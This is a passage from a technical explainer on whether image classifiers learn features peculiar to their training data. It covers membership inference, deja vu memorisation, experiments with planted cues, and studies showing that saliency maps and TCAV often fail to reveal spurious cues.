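$$\sum_j w_jx_j+b,\qquad w_j=\frac{\hat\mu_j-\mu_j^*}{\sigma_j^2},\qquad b=\sum_j\frac{\mu_j^{*2}-\hat\mu_j^2}{2\sigma_j^2}.$$

A feature's weight is its training mean minus its population mean, divided by its variance. Suppose a feature averages 0.6 in the training photographs and 0.5 in the population, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its weight is $0.1/0.04=2.5$, and a photograph with a value of 0.9 has a 71% chance of being a training image. If the standard deviation were 0.4, the weight would be 0.625 and the chance 55%, because a value of 0.9 would then be unremarkable in either group.

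If the variances differ, the squared terms don't cancel and the rule is no longer linear. A cue that occurs in only one photograph also fits the assumptions badly. In the invented network, the pink channel's activation is 0.1 on ordinary photographs and 1.5 on a single one, which is far from a bell curve. The derivation explains why a shifted mean is evidence, but the exact probabilities it gives for a pink wall would be unreliable.

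### Subtracting a proxy model

The attacker in this scenario knows neither mean, but the network's weights contain information about the training mean. Under the same assumptions, a linear classifier that fits its training data gives feature $j$ the weight $\hat W_j=\hat\mu_j/\sigma_j^2$ for the person in question. A *proxy model*, trained in the same way on other data from the population, has the weight $\tilde W_j=\tilde\mu_j/\sigma_j^2$, where $\tilde\mu_j$ is the mean in the proxy's own sample. The difference is

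$$\hat W_j-\tilde W_j=\frac{\hat\mu_j-\tilde\mu_j}{\sigma_j^2}\approx w_j .$$

The approximation is good when the proxy's sample resembles the population. If the sample is small, a feature can also stand out because the proxy's data happen to contain less of it than the population does. Averaging over several proxies reduces this problem. Leino and Fredrikson used ten for real data.

One test of the subtraction used artificial Gaussian data with ten classes and 75 features. For classifiers trained on 100 records, subtracting a proxy's weights identified training records with 60.5% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for a rule that used the true means. With 400 training records, the figures were 55.0% and 56.8%. Random guessing would be right half the time. The classifiers labelled all the training and test data correctly, so a network can use features in a way that is peculiar to its training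 data even when its training and test accuracy are equal.

Subtraction may not be the best comparison for data that aren't Gaussian, so in a second version of the method, a small neural network learns how to compare the two sets of weights. Its training examples come from *shadow models*, which stand in for the target and whose training data the attacker knows. On the artificial data, the network learned to do almost exactly what subtraction does.

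### Making the units correspond

Subtraction works only if both models have the same features, and two deep networks rarely do. Even if two networks have the same design and training data, channel 12 may respond to pink in one and to vertical edges in the other, because each starts training from different random weights.

Leino and Fredrikson solve this by keeping the lower part of the target network, $\hat h$. They run the proxy's photographs through it and train only a new upper part, $\tilde g$, on the resulting activations. Channel 12 is then the same channel for the target's upper part, $\hat g$, and for the proxy's. Influence averaged along the line from zero takes the place of the weights:

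$$w_j(z)=\chi_j(\hat g,z)-\chi_j(\tilde g,z).$$

In the invented network, the pink channel's influence along this line is 8/3 on the pink photograph. Suppose the wall appears nowhere else, and the proxy learns to score Blair by the face channel alone. Or suppose pink walls are common behind Blair, and the proxy learns the same function as the target.

| Upper part of the network | Influence of the pink channel | Its contribution to Blair's score |
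|---|---|---|
| Target | 8/3 | 4 |
| Proxy, wall in one photograph only | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy, wall common behind Blair | 8/3 | 4 |

The difference in contribution is 4 if the wall is idiosyncratic and 0 if it is generally useful. The target's own numbers are the same in both cases.

The shared lower layers can hide an idiosyncratic feature, because the target learned them partly from the pink photograph. For example, a late channel might respond to Blair's face in ordinary photographs and to the wall in the pink one. A proxy will give this channel a high weight because it predicts Blair's face well. Both networks will then rely on it equally for the pink photograph, so subtraction will show no difference. Cutting the network at an earlier layer might reveal the difference, because the proxy would then have to learn for itself how to combine the wall and the face.

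The opposite error is also possible. If no proxy photograph activates the pink channel, the weights on that channel stay close to their random starting values during training. The proxy may then respond to pink by accident, in either direction, so it is important to train several proxies from different starting weights.

### How well the method identifies training images

Leino and Fredrikson tested the method on nine real datasets, including images and medical, financial and census records. As with the faces, they trained the target on a quarter of the data. They gave the attacker half, and the attacker had to tell the target's training records from the remaining quarter. The results are averages over ten random splits.

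The four image datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Labeled Faces in the Wild, and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For the image networks, the comparison was applied to every layer, and another small network was trained to combine the answers. The simplest alternative is to guess that an image was in the training data if the target network labels it correctly.

| Dataset | Target's training and test accuracy | Guessing from correctness | Subtracting proxies | Learned comparison |
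|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8%, 98.7% | .506 | .575 | .521 |
| Faces | 99.3%, 82.9% | .582 | .618 | .619 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6%, 66.4% | .666 | .686 | .709 |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.7%, 31.2% | .831 | .847 | .872 |

A simple test guesses that a photograph was in the training set if the classifier labels it correctly. On faces, this guess is right for 99.3% of the training photographs and 17.1% of the others, an average of 58.2%. Using evidence from inside the network raised the average to 61.9%, or about 21 more correct guesses among 570 photographs. An older method that trains on shadow models' outputs reached 59.7%. Most of the accuracy above chance was therefore available from correctness alone.

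The MNIST result is better evidence that networks use features idiosyncratically. The target's accuracy was only 1.1 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, so whether it classified an image correctly was almost no help in telling whether it had trained on that image. Subtracting proxies still achieved .575.

They also made the method more cautious by raising the threshold for counting an image as a training image above the scores of 90% or 99% of a sample of known non-training images. On every image dataset, including MNIST, at least 75% of the images that passed with the learned comparison were training images. However, few images may pass such a strict threshold. If 1% of the new images passed, 75% precision would mean that only about 3% of the training images did.

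On all four image datasets, combining the layers worked better than using any single layer. On MNIST, the combined method's advantage over random guessing was larger than the sum of the separate layers' advantages. The layers therefore provide partly different evidence, and a researcher who examines only one may miss idiosyncratic feature use in the others.

More training data generally made the method less successful, as the sunglasses example would suggest. On the full census dataset of 48,841 records, the method's accuracy was less than two percentage points above chance. The image datasets did not follow this pattern closely. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are much larger than the face dataset, but the method was most accurate on them, probably because the networks overfitted them so badly.

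Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can change the network. In these experiments, it damaged the face classifier too much to be a good way to make a proxy. A weak setting lowered the classifier's test accuracy from about 84% to 46%, yet protected the training photographs less than dropout did. With the strongest setting, the attack was only 53.5% accurate, but the classifier identified 12% of test photographs correctly, which is worse than picking one of the five people at random.

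### Why this does not verify a single feature

Success at identifying training images is indirect evidence that networks use some features in ways peculiar to their training data, but it does not support the claim that a particular channel does so on a particular photograph.

The arithmetic of the subtraction version makes the problem clear. Because influence along the line from zero satisfies completeness, the score that decides whether an image counts as a training image is, for each layer,

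$$\sum_j\bigl(\chi_j(\hat g,z)-\chi_j(\tilde g,z)\bigr)z_j+\hat g(0)-\tilde g(0)=\hat g(z)-\tilde g(z).$$

The total is the target's output for the person minus the proxy's output, so it does not depend on the individual influences. Any other division of the outputs among the channels would lead to the same guess, as long as the contributions added up to the outputs. Even perfect accuracy would therefore not show that the method had assigned the influence to the right channel.

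For the pink photograph, the target gives Blair 4.5 points and the proxy gives him 0.5. The difference of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98% that the photograph was in the training data. Another photograph could have the same difference because of ten small details worth 0.4 points each, without any cue that a person could name. The learned comparison may not subtract the scores, so this relationship may not hold for it, but it also combines evidence from all the units before guessing.

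Leino and Fredrikson did not know which features were really idiosyncratic, so they could check only whether each guess about an image was right. On faces, nearly four in ten guesses were wrong. Checking the features themselves requires experimenters to plant cues.

### Newer membership tests

Researchers have since developed stronger tests that also look inside the network. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) generates an artificial image whose internal activations resemble the candidate image's, then applies an existing membership test to the artificial one. In its experiments, this raised the *AUC*, the probability that a random training image scores higher than a random new one, from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88. For language models, *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) achieved an average AUC of 0.85 using internal activations and attention patterns.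 Unlike Leino and Fredrikson's method, it must be trained on texts already known to be inside or outside the model's training data.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues that such tests are a weak threat to privacy under realistic conditions. Its conditions require the target's training accuracy to be at most ten percentage points above its test accuracy, and the face classifier fails this with a gap of 16 points. The paper also assumes that only 10% of the candidates are training records and requires a precision of at least 95%. At that 10% share, the 75% precision on MNIST would fall to 25%, by the same calculation as for the sunglasses.

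Jebreel and colleagues also cite a finding that the records a strong attack identifies as vulnerable often change from one run to the next. If the same is true of single cues, one network may learn the pink wall while another trained on the same data ignores it. A higher AUC would not reveal this, because AUC measures the ranking of whole images.

### Inferring an object from its background

*Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a background can reveal what stood in front of it in the training photograph, a question much closer to the one about the pink wall. It studies *self-supervised* image models, which learn without labels. Training encourages such a model to give different crops of the same picture similar representations (lists of internal activations). A patch of water may therefore end up with a representation close to that of the black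 swan beside it.

Water often appears with birds, so a model can predict a bird from water without memorising an image. Meehan and colleagues attribute an association in a training image to correlation if other models trained on similar data without that image would probably make it too, and to memorisation otherwise. They split ImageNet's training images into three sets and trained a target model on one and a reference model on another. For each of the target's training images, they took the largest crop that did not overlap any labelled object. They then predicted the object from the labels of the images in the third set whose representations were closest to the crop's.

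Each image falls into one of four groups, depending on which model leads to the right answer. For a model trained with a method called VICReg for 1,000 passes through the data, the sizes of two groups show how much memorisation there was:

| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Target model right** | Correlated | Memorised (over 15%) |
| **Target model wrong** | Right by chance (under 5%) | No association |

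The reference model never saw these images, so it can't have memorised them, and how often only the reference model is right shows how often two models disagree by chance. After subtracting these chance cases, at least 10% of the images still count as memorised.

Two pictures of dams illustrate the difference. In one, the background crop contained part of a concrete structure, and both models retrieved images of dams. In the other, the crop contained only water. The reference model retrieved images of things found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines, but the target model retrieved only images of dams.

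The usual check for overfitting, which compares training and test accuracy, missed most of this. Meehan and colleagues compared the two models' accuracy on the 20% of images for which each was most confident. Between 250 and 1,000 passes through the data, the difference grew from under 10 percentage points to over 30, while the gap between training and test accuracy for a simple classifier on the same representations changed by only a few points.

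These percentages do not apply to face classifiers. A classifier trained with labels showed a much smaller difference between target and reference than VICReg did. Like a probe, the test shows that the representation encodes the link between background and object, but not that this link affects a classifier's output.

Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, extended the design to models trained on pictures with captions. They used a picture's caption to retrieve public images, then counted how many of the picture's objects appeared in those images. The target model's advantage over a reference model shrank as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs. With 10 million pairs, the advantage was still very large for a small number of pictures, so a model may have memorised a particular photograph even if its average advantage is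 low.

*Captured by Captions* (2025) criticises this version for ignoring visual patterns other than objects, and for assuming that similar public images are available. The first criticism would apply to a pink wall, which an object detector might not report.

Training a second large model is often impractical. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a simpler classifier that learns to predict the object directly from background crops. The classifier's estimates of total memorisation were similar to those from a second model. Publicly available models tested this way showed less memorisation than the same kinds of model trained on less data.

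Different reference models agreed on only about 40% of individual images. They could produce similar totals while disagreeing about which images were predictable from their backgrounds. A judgment about a single image should therefore be based on more than one reference model.

The same issue arises with language models, which may complete a sentence correctly because they memorised it or because its ending is common. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a measure of memorisation that adjusts for how common the ending is. In a small experiment, this measure had a correlation of 0.71 with one that requires training several models.

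### A comparison for one suspected cue

For the pink wall, a researcher can combine these designs by training one group of networks with the photograph and another with a different picture of Blair in its place. Both groups should use the same training procedure and otherwise the same data. When the effect is large, five networks per group, all starting from different random weights, are enough for a useful comparison.

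Units in one network won't correspond to units in another, so the researcher has to compare the networks' outputs. For each network, the researcher measures how much Blair's score rises relative to Powell's when the wall in a photograph is pink instead of grey. The researcher should measure this on the original photograph and on several edited photographs that none of the networks trained on. Because score sizes can vary between networks, it helps to divide each result by the standard deviation of the difference between Blair's and Powell's scores on ordinary photographs.

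Experimenters should fix the threshold before training. One reasonable choice is to require that the wall have a larger effect in every network trained with the photograph than in any network trained without it, and that the average effects differ by at least one standard deviation. If the photograph made no difference, complete separation in this direction would occur by chance once in 252 times, because there are 252 ways to choose five networks out of ten.

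The five networks trained with the photograph should all be new. The researcher suspected the wall because it stood out in the original network, so including that network would bias the comparison. Its result should still be reported alongside the others. If the wall has a large effect in the original network but almost none in the five new ones, the original may have learned the cue by chance, because of its random starting weights.

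If the wall affects all ten networks, they may have learned the same association from other training photographs, or they may react to large areas of strong colour.

Complete separation shows that the networks learned to use the wall from the photograph, but the wall might still predict Blair in the population. Kokhlikyan and colleagues distinguish these possibilities with two definitions of memorisation. Under the first, a model has memorised an image if it can infer something from the background that the population's correlations would not predict. Under the second, it has memorised the image if it loses this ability when the image is left out of its training data.

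An image can meet one definition and not the other. Suppose only one training photograph shows Blair in profile. Networks trained without it may fail to recognise his profile, although his profile is an excellent cue in new photographs. Conversely, if two photographers photographed Blair in front of the same wall, a network trained without one picture can still learn the cue from the other. The researcher should therefore remove all near-duplicates together.

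To check the population, the researcher can collect new photographs with pink walls and count how many show Blair. Suppose he appears in 20% of all photographs, and the threshold for a generally useful cue is twice that, or 40%. If 8 of 40 new photographs with pink walls show him, his share is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 35%. The whole interval is below the threshold, so the wall counts as idiosyncratic. If 20 of the 40 showed him, the interval would be about 35% to 65%, which includes 40%, so the researcher would need more photographs to decide.

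If there are no new photographs with pink walls, a classifier trained only on the backgrounds of other photographs can test whether backgrounds in general predict Blair. It can't test whether pink walls do, because its training data contains none. The researcher could then conclude that the network learned to use the pink wall from one photograph, but not that pink walls are useless for identifying Blair in other photographs.

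## Checking the test on planted cues

Every check for the pink wall can give the wrong answer. Experimenters can't measure how often this happens with natural photographs, because nobody knows for certain which cues a network has learned from them, so they plant a cue. They add a pattern to some training images of one class and train a network on the edited data, then train a second, clean network on the original data. The two should match in everything else, including their starting weights and the order in which they receive the images. Someone who doesn't know which network is which then runs the test on both.

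For the face classifier, the experimenters could paste a pink wall behind Blair in a single training photograph. There are then four situations to check:

| | Test image with the wall | Test image without the wall |
|---|---|---|
| **Network that uses the wall** | A test that finds nothing has missed the cue | A very good test might still find a trace of the cue |
| **Network that does not use it** | A test that flags the wall has given a false alarm | A test that flags the wall has given a false alarm |

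The *detection rate* is the share of cue-using networks in which the test finds the cue. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of other networks in which the test wrongly reports the cue. Both rates are needed to judge a test, because one that flagged every network would have a detection rate of 100%.

The rows of the table depend on what a network uses, which may differ from what the experimenters planted. A network may not use a pattern that occurs in one image out of thousands, and in that case the test has not failed if it doesn't find the pattern.

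### How few images are enough

Yang and colleagues planted patterns in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. Each dataset has 50,000 or 60,000 training images. The seven patterns were three small shapes, three fields of random noise of increasing strength, and one that resembles the digit 1, which they added to images of the digit 0. The number of images with a planted pattern ranged from none to several thousand.

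To measure what a network had learned, they defined a *spurious score*. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the network gives the target class $c$ for image $x$, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the same image with the pattern added. The score is the share of test images for which the pattern raises this probability by more than a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{spurious score}=\Pr_x\bigl[f_c(\Phi(x))-f_c(x)>\epsilon\bigr].$$

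They set $\epsilon$ to one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for ten classes. An image whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.15 therefore counts, even though its predicted label probably stays the same. An image that starts at 0.97 cannot count, because its probability can rise by at most 0.03.

Yang and colleagues trained five networks with different random seeds for each setting. With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly between zero and three planted images in all six combinations of dataset and target class. A single planted image among 60,000 was sometimes enough to raise it. Noise that covered the whole picture generally produced higher scores than small shapes did, which suggests that a background such as a wall may be easier to learn than a small object such as a badge. The CIFAR-10 networks learned the patterns even though training randomly shifted the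 images.

Test accuracy barely reflected this, staying between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10 across all these networks. Adding the pattern to test images of the other classes lowered accuracy, and the drop began to grow at roughly 10 to 100 planted images. But strong noise also lowered the accuracy of networks trained without it, so a network's reaction to the pattern is evidence of learning only if it is larger than a clean network's.

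Natural cues were less reliable. Yang and colleagues used NICO++, which contains photographs of sixty kinds of object in six contexts, such as autumn or water. They removed one context from the training data, then put back a few images of a single class in that context, for example aeroplanes in autumn. They counted how many test images of other things in autumn the network labelled "aeroplane". Adding ten images had a significant effect in five of nine trials.

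They also analysed a linear model, in which reliance on the cue jumps as soon as the share of planted images rises above zero. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a share $\gamma$ of the images contains the cue, and $r$ is the part of their label that the other features leave unexplained. Suppose also that the cue's input varies at random with variance $\sigma^2$ in all images, independently of everything else. Least squares then gives the cue a weight of about

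$$w=\frac{\gamma\,r}{\gamma+\sigma^2}.$$

A rare cue is easy to learn when nothing else in the training data resembles it. If the cue's input varies only because of the cue, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the weight is $r$, however rare the cue is. With one planted image in 60,000 and $\sigma^2 = 0.0001$, the weight falls to about a seventh of $r$.

Adding noise to the inputs increases $\sigma^2$, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, adds another term to the denominator. Both lowered the spurious score in Yang and colleagues' networks without much loss of accuracy, though neither prevented the spurious learning completely. Limiting the size of the gradients during training also helped, but it reduced accuracy.

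### Features that occur once

In *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) studied cues that occur in exactly one training image. Their motivating example is a patient's name that a hospital failed to delete from an X-ray. They placed a 5×5-pixel letter A near the top left corner of one image and trained a network on the whole dataset.

When they had access to the training data, they compared the probability the network gave the planted image's class when the letter was present with the probability when a random patch was in the same place. Even in the strongest cases, the one small letter had only a modest effect. For one of the five images with the strongest effects, out of 100 chosen at random from MNIST, the average probability was 50% with the letter and 44% with a random patch. For some of the other images, the letter had less effect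 than the random patch.

Their second score requires only the letter and the network's output probabilities. It starts from clean images $x_c$ from another dataset and adds either the letter, which gives $x_u$, or a random patch, which gives $x_r$. The difference between two sets of probabilities is measured by the *KL divergence*, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is zero when they are identical. The score is

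$$M=\operatorname{mean}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x_c)\,\|\,f(x_u)\bigr)-\operatorname{mean}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x_c)\,\|\,f(x_r)\bigr).$$

If $M$ is positive, the letter changes the output more than random patches do, and Hartley and Tsaftaris count the letter as memorised.

*Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, checked this rule on networks trained with and without a planted letter. Scores were positive for none of the 15 networks trained on clean MNIST data and for eight of the 15 trained with the letter. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 15 clean networks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The seven negative results among networks trained with the letter are harder to interpret, because those networks may never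 have learned it.

All 15 clean networks scored below zero. If the letter and the random patches disturbed a clean network equally, about half the scores should have been positive, and the chance of 15 negative scores would be 1 in 32,768. Random patches evidently disturb these networks more than a tidy letter does, so a network that had learned the letter slightly might still get a negative score. Other letters would be a fairer comparison than random pixels, just as a pink wall should be compared with a wall of another colour.

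The usual ways to reduce overfitting did not prevent memorisation. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the average score was 0.018 without them, 0.13 with randomly altered copies of the training images, 0.38 with dropout and 1.7 with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Hartley and Tsaftaris suggest that altered copies give the network more examples of the letter. However, they averaged only over the planted images with positive scores, so a method that made memorisation rarer but stronger would also raise the average. The results therefore don't prove that these methods make memorisation worse overall.

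Whether a network learned the letter also depended on chance. The same planted image gave positive scores with some random seeds and negative scores with others. The image's difficulty had a correlation of only 0.43 with the score on MNIST and none on the other two datasets. Because one network can learn a cue that another trained with a different seed does not, an experiment with a single planted network provides little evidence about how well a test works.

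In the last hidden layer of a fully connected network, Hartley and Tsaftaris found one unit that was active for the letter but not for random patches, and another that was active for both. So at least one network encoded a feature from a single training image in an identifiable unit, but activations alone don't show how much the output depended on that unit.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such cues. They trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. In each task they planted a cue in one class: a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

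They made sure that the networks had learned the cue. Their own version of the spurious score is measured by adding the cue to images that the network does not assign to the cue's class. The score is the fraction of these images that the network then moves to that class. A network counted as "spurious" if the score was above 0.85, and as "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. This check makes the ground truth much firmer than planting the cue alone would, but it also restricts the results to cues that almost completely control the output.

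The study covered three kinds of explanation. Four methods produce a map of important pixels:

- *Gradient* uses the size of each pixel's gradient.
- *SmoothGrad* averages gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image.
- *Integrated gradients* follows the line from a black image.
- *Guided backpropagation* changes the gradient calculation by discarding negative values at each ReLU.

The other two kinds of explanation were TCAV, which tests a concept chosen by the user, and influence functions, which rank the training images.

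For the maps, Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with *SSIM*, an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. They defined three measures of reliability:

- The *known spurious signal detection measure* compares a spurious network's map for an image with the cue to an ideal map that highlights only the cue. High values are good.
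- The *false alarm measure* compares the maps of a normal and a spurious network for an image with the cue. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map. High values are bad in both cases.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* compares the two networks' maps for an image without the cue. A high value means that someone who looks only at ordinary images would probably notice nothing.

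The results for the hospital tag were as follows, in the order hand, knee, dogs:

| Method | Spurious network and ideal map | Normal network and ideal map | Both networks, image with tag | Both networks, image without tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | .65, .51, .71 | .56, .42, .76 | .51, .46, .59 | .37, .32, .42 |
| SmoothGrad | .66, .49, .76 | .53, .48, .73 | .55, .47, .64 | .39, .33, .41 |
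| Integrated gradients | .67, .47, .79 | .46, .41, .77 | .53, .45, .68 | .35, .35, .39 |
| Guided backpropagation | .81, .76, .88 | .61, .63, .81 | .68, .69, .73 | .75, .66, .64 |

The first column shows that all four methods highlighted the tag at least moderately well in most cases, with guided backpropagation doing best. Taken alone, these results suggest that the maps are a good way to confirm a suspected cue.

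The second column undermines that conclusion, because the maps also highlighted the tag for networks that did not rely on it. For the dogs, the plain gradient map matched the tag better for normal networks (.76) than for spurious ones (.71). With SmoothGrad on the knee X-rays, the two scores were almost equal. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the network relied on it. Integrated gradients on the hand X-rays gave the clearest separation, .67 against .46.

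All the methods did poorly on the blurred background. Similarity to the ideal map was between .13 and .35, even though the networks relied on the blur as heavily as on the tag. This is partly a limitation of maps, because a viewer can't tell from a highlighted background that its sharpness matters.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no reliable warning of an unknown cue. But the figures in the last column are hard to interpret. Three methods have values between .32 and .42, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the two networks' maps for ordinary images did differ. Two normal networks with different starting weights might differ just as much, and the measure has no baseline from such a pair.

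### Concepts and training images

*TCAV* needs a set of images that contain the concept, such as a hospital tag. A linear probe learns to separate them from other images by their activations in one layer, and its weights define a direction $v$ in that layer. TCAV then calculates how fast the class score rises when the activations move in this direction:

$$\nabla_z\, g(z)\cdot v .$$

Internal influence averages this same gradient. In the invented network, a direction that involves only the pink channel gives a value of 4 on the pink image, and one that involves only the unused third channel gives 0. The result therefore depends on which channels the probe uses. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that such probes often achieve high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only accompany the concept.

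Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for those cues explicitly, and that it gave fewer false alarms than the maps. It detected the blur less reliably. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for normal and spurious networks did not differ significantly, so a user who doesn't think to test for the tag would not find it this way.

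Ranking the training images had the same limitation. If the test image had a tag, training images with tags were more common near the top of a spurious network's ranking, but the user still had to pick a test image with a tag and notice what the top-ranked training images had in common.

### A study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog classifiers with the help of explanations. About half had trained a machine learning model before. One group learned beforehand about possible spurious cues and the other did not. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

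| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the informed participants who used TCAV gave the spurious network a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who did not know about the cue.

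Uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the spurious network one point lower than the normal one, while those who saw no explanations rated the two equally. But a rating of 3 might not stop anyone from deploying the network. Participants who saw ranked training images gave both networks equally middling ratings, so their caution wasn't a response to the cue.

Of the two groups, people who suspect a pink wall are better placed, because they can choose images that contain it and test the class "Tony Blair". Adebayo and colleagues recommend this for visible cues, but the false alarms remain a problem.

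### Information that people overlook

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these reliability measures are hard to interpret. To show this, they calculated the measures for invented heatmaps of pure noise. These heatmaps contained no information about the network, but they scored .965 on the measure for known cues, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps.

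Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a classifier. They trained 100 networks with a planted cue and 100 without, then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each to tell which kind of network had produced an explanation. The *Explainer Divergence Score* is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. An explanation method that carries no information about the cue scores about 50%, and the noise heatmaps scored 51%.

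The images were computer-generated shapes from two collections, dSprites and 3dshapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe and noise. Cardozo and colleagues tested integrated gradients, a method for ranking training images, and a method for extracting concepts:

| Collection and method | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, integrated gradients | .799 | .831 | .717 |
| dSprites, ranked training images | .887 | .881 | .795 |
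| dSprites, concepts | .715 | .707 | .744 |
| 3dshapes, integrated gradients | 1.00 | .996 | .987 |
| 3dshapes, ranked training images | .675 | .867 | .703 |
| 3dshapes, concepts | .595 | .720 | .569 |

The most surprising results were for images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to its class. On 3dshapes, the heatmaps for these images still revealed the kind of network at least 98% of the time, even though a person could see no obvious sign of it in the heatmaps. On dSprites, they revealed it only 59% to 69% of the time.

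This seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion about unknown cues, but the second classifier was trained on 140 networks whose status the experimenters knew, and every network in the planted group had the same kind of cue. Someone with a single network and no idea what to look for has no such training data. The experiment shows that explanations contain traces of a planted cue, but a person may not be able to find them. The classifier may also have detected side effects of training on edited images instead of the network's use of the cue.

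### Highlights on anything conspicuous

The false alarms are even clearer in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), which trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, 25 on each of three versions of the data. The first version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second had it on half the images of each class, and the third had no watermarks.

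The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on similar test images, but 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common in both classes. An accurate explanation should therefore have given the watermark more importance in these networks than in the others.

The five methods tested hardly distinguished networks for which the watermark had predicted the class in training from the others. They were integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, all of which divide importance among pixels. In all three groups of networks, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether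 it had predicted the class in training explained only 2% or 3%. The watermark received the most importance in the networks trained without any watermarks.

A simple edge filter, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar maps. Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had the high values. Two methods, Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation, then gave the watermark *less* importance than the same area without it, although the pictures looked the same. This suggests that the size of the pixel values accounted for much of the effect.

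However, Clark and colleagues took absolute values and averaged over the colours, which removes any difference between evidence for dogs and evidence for cats. They also judged the explanations by the training data, but a network may benefit from reacting to a watermark that doesn't predict the class. For example, if the watermark covers part of the animal, the rest of the watermark can help the network estimate how much brightness to subtract.

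A feature with this role is called a *suppressor*. Suppose one channel responds to a face plus glare, $a=\text{face}+\text{glare}$, and another responds to glare alone, $b=\text{glare}$. The best score is $a-b$, so the second channel has an influence of −1 even if glare is equally common in everyone's photographs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients and integrated gradients among the methods that give importance to such variables. The axiom of linear agreement requires internal influence to do the same. This result correctly indicates that the network uses glare, but it would be an error to take it as evidence that glare predicts the person.

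In the experiment with patches on dogs and ships, the explanation did change with the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* varied the share of dog images with a patch over 17 values from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, more of the most important pixels on patched ships fell inside the patch. The patch was equally conspicuous at every share, so its appearance cannot explain the increase. Planting a cue at several frequencies is a good way to separate the effect of training from the effect of the cue's appearance.

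### What carries over to internal influence

None of these experiments tested influence on units inside a network. But several of the methods are versions of the same measure with the slice at the pixels, so that $h$ leaves the image unchanged and $g$ is the whole network. The gradient map is influence at a single image, apart from the absolute value. SmoothGrad is influence over a cloud of altered copies, and integrated gradients gives contributions along a line. Their failures are therefore a reason to be cautious about internal influence.

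This test probably fails just as much on images without the cue, since the pink channel has no influence on ordinary photographs. Conspicuous patterns probably affect contributions more than influences, because bright edges produce high activations in many channels whether or not the cue was in the training data. A channel with an activation of 10 and an influence of 0.1 contributes as much as one with an activation of 1 and an influence of 1. Ranking channels by both contribution and influence, and comparing the values with those for another equally conspicuous pattern, would help expose such cases.

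Measuring channels may also have advantages over comparing pixel maps. A channel's influence is a number in units of the class score, so it can show that one network is far more sensitive than another, which a visual comparison of two maps can miss. A channel could also respond to blur, which a pixel map can't display. And the researcher can set the channel to zero, which would expose many of the false alarms. These are reasons to test the method on planted cues, but we can't infer its error rates from them.

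Explainer Divergence Scores would need adapting, because channels, unlike pixels, don't correspond from one network to the next. The second classifier would need inputs that can be compared across networks, such as the sorted influences of all the channels or the effect of an ablation on the score.

### The impossibility theorems

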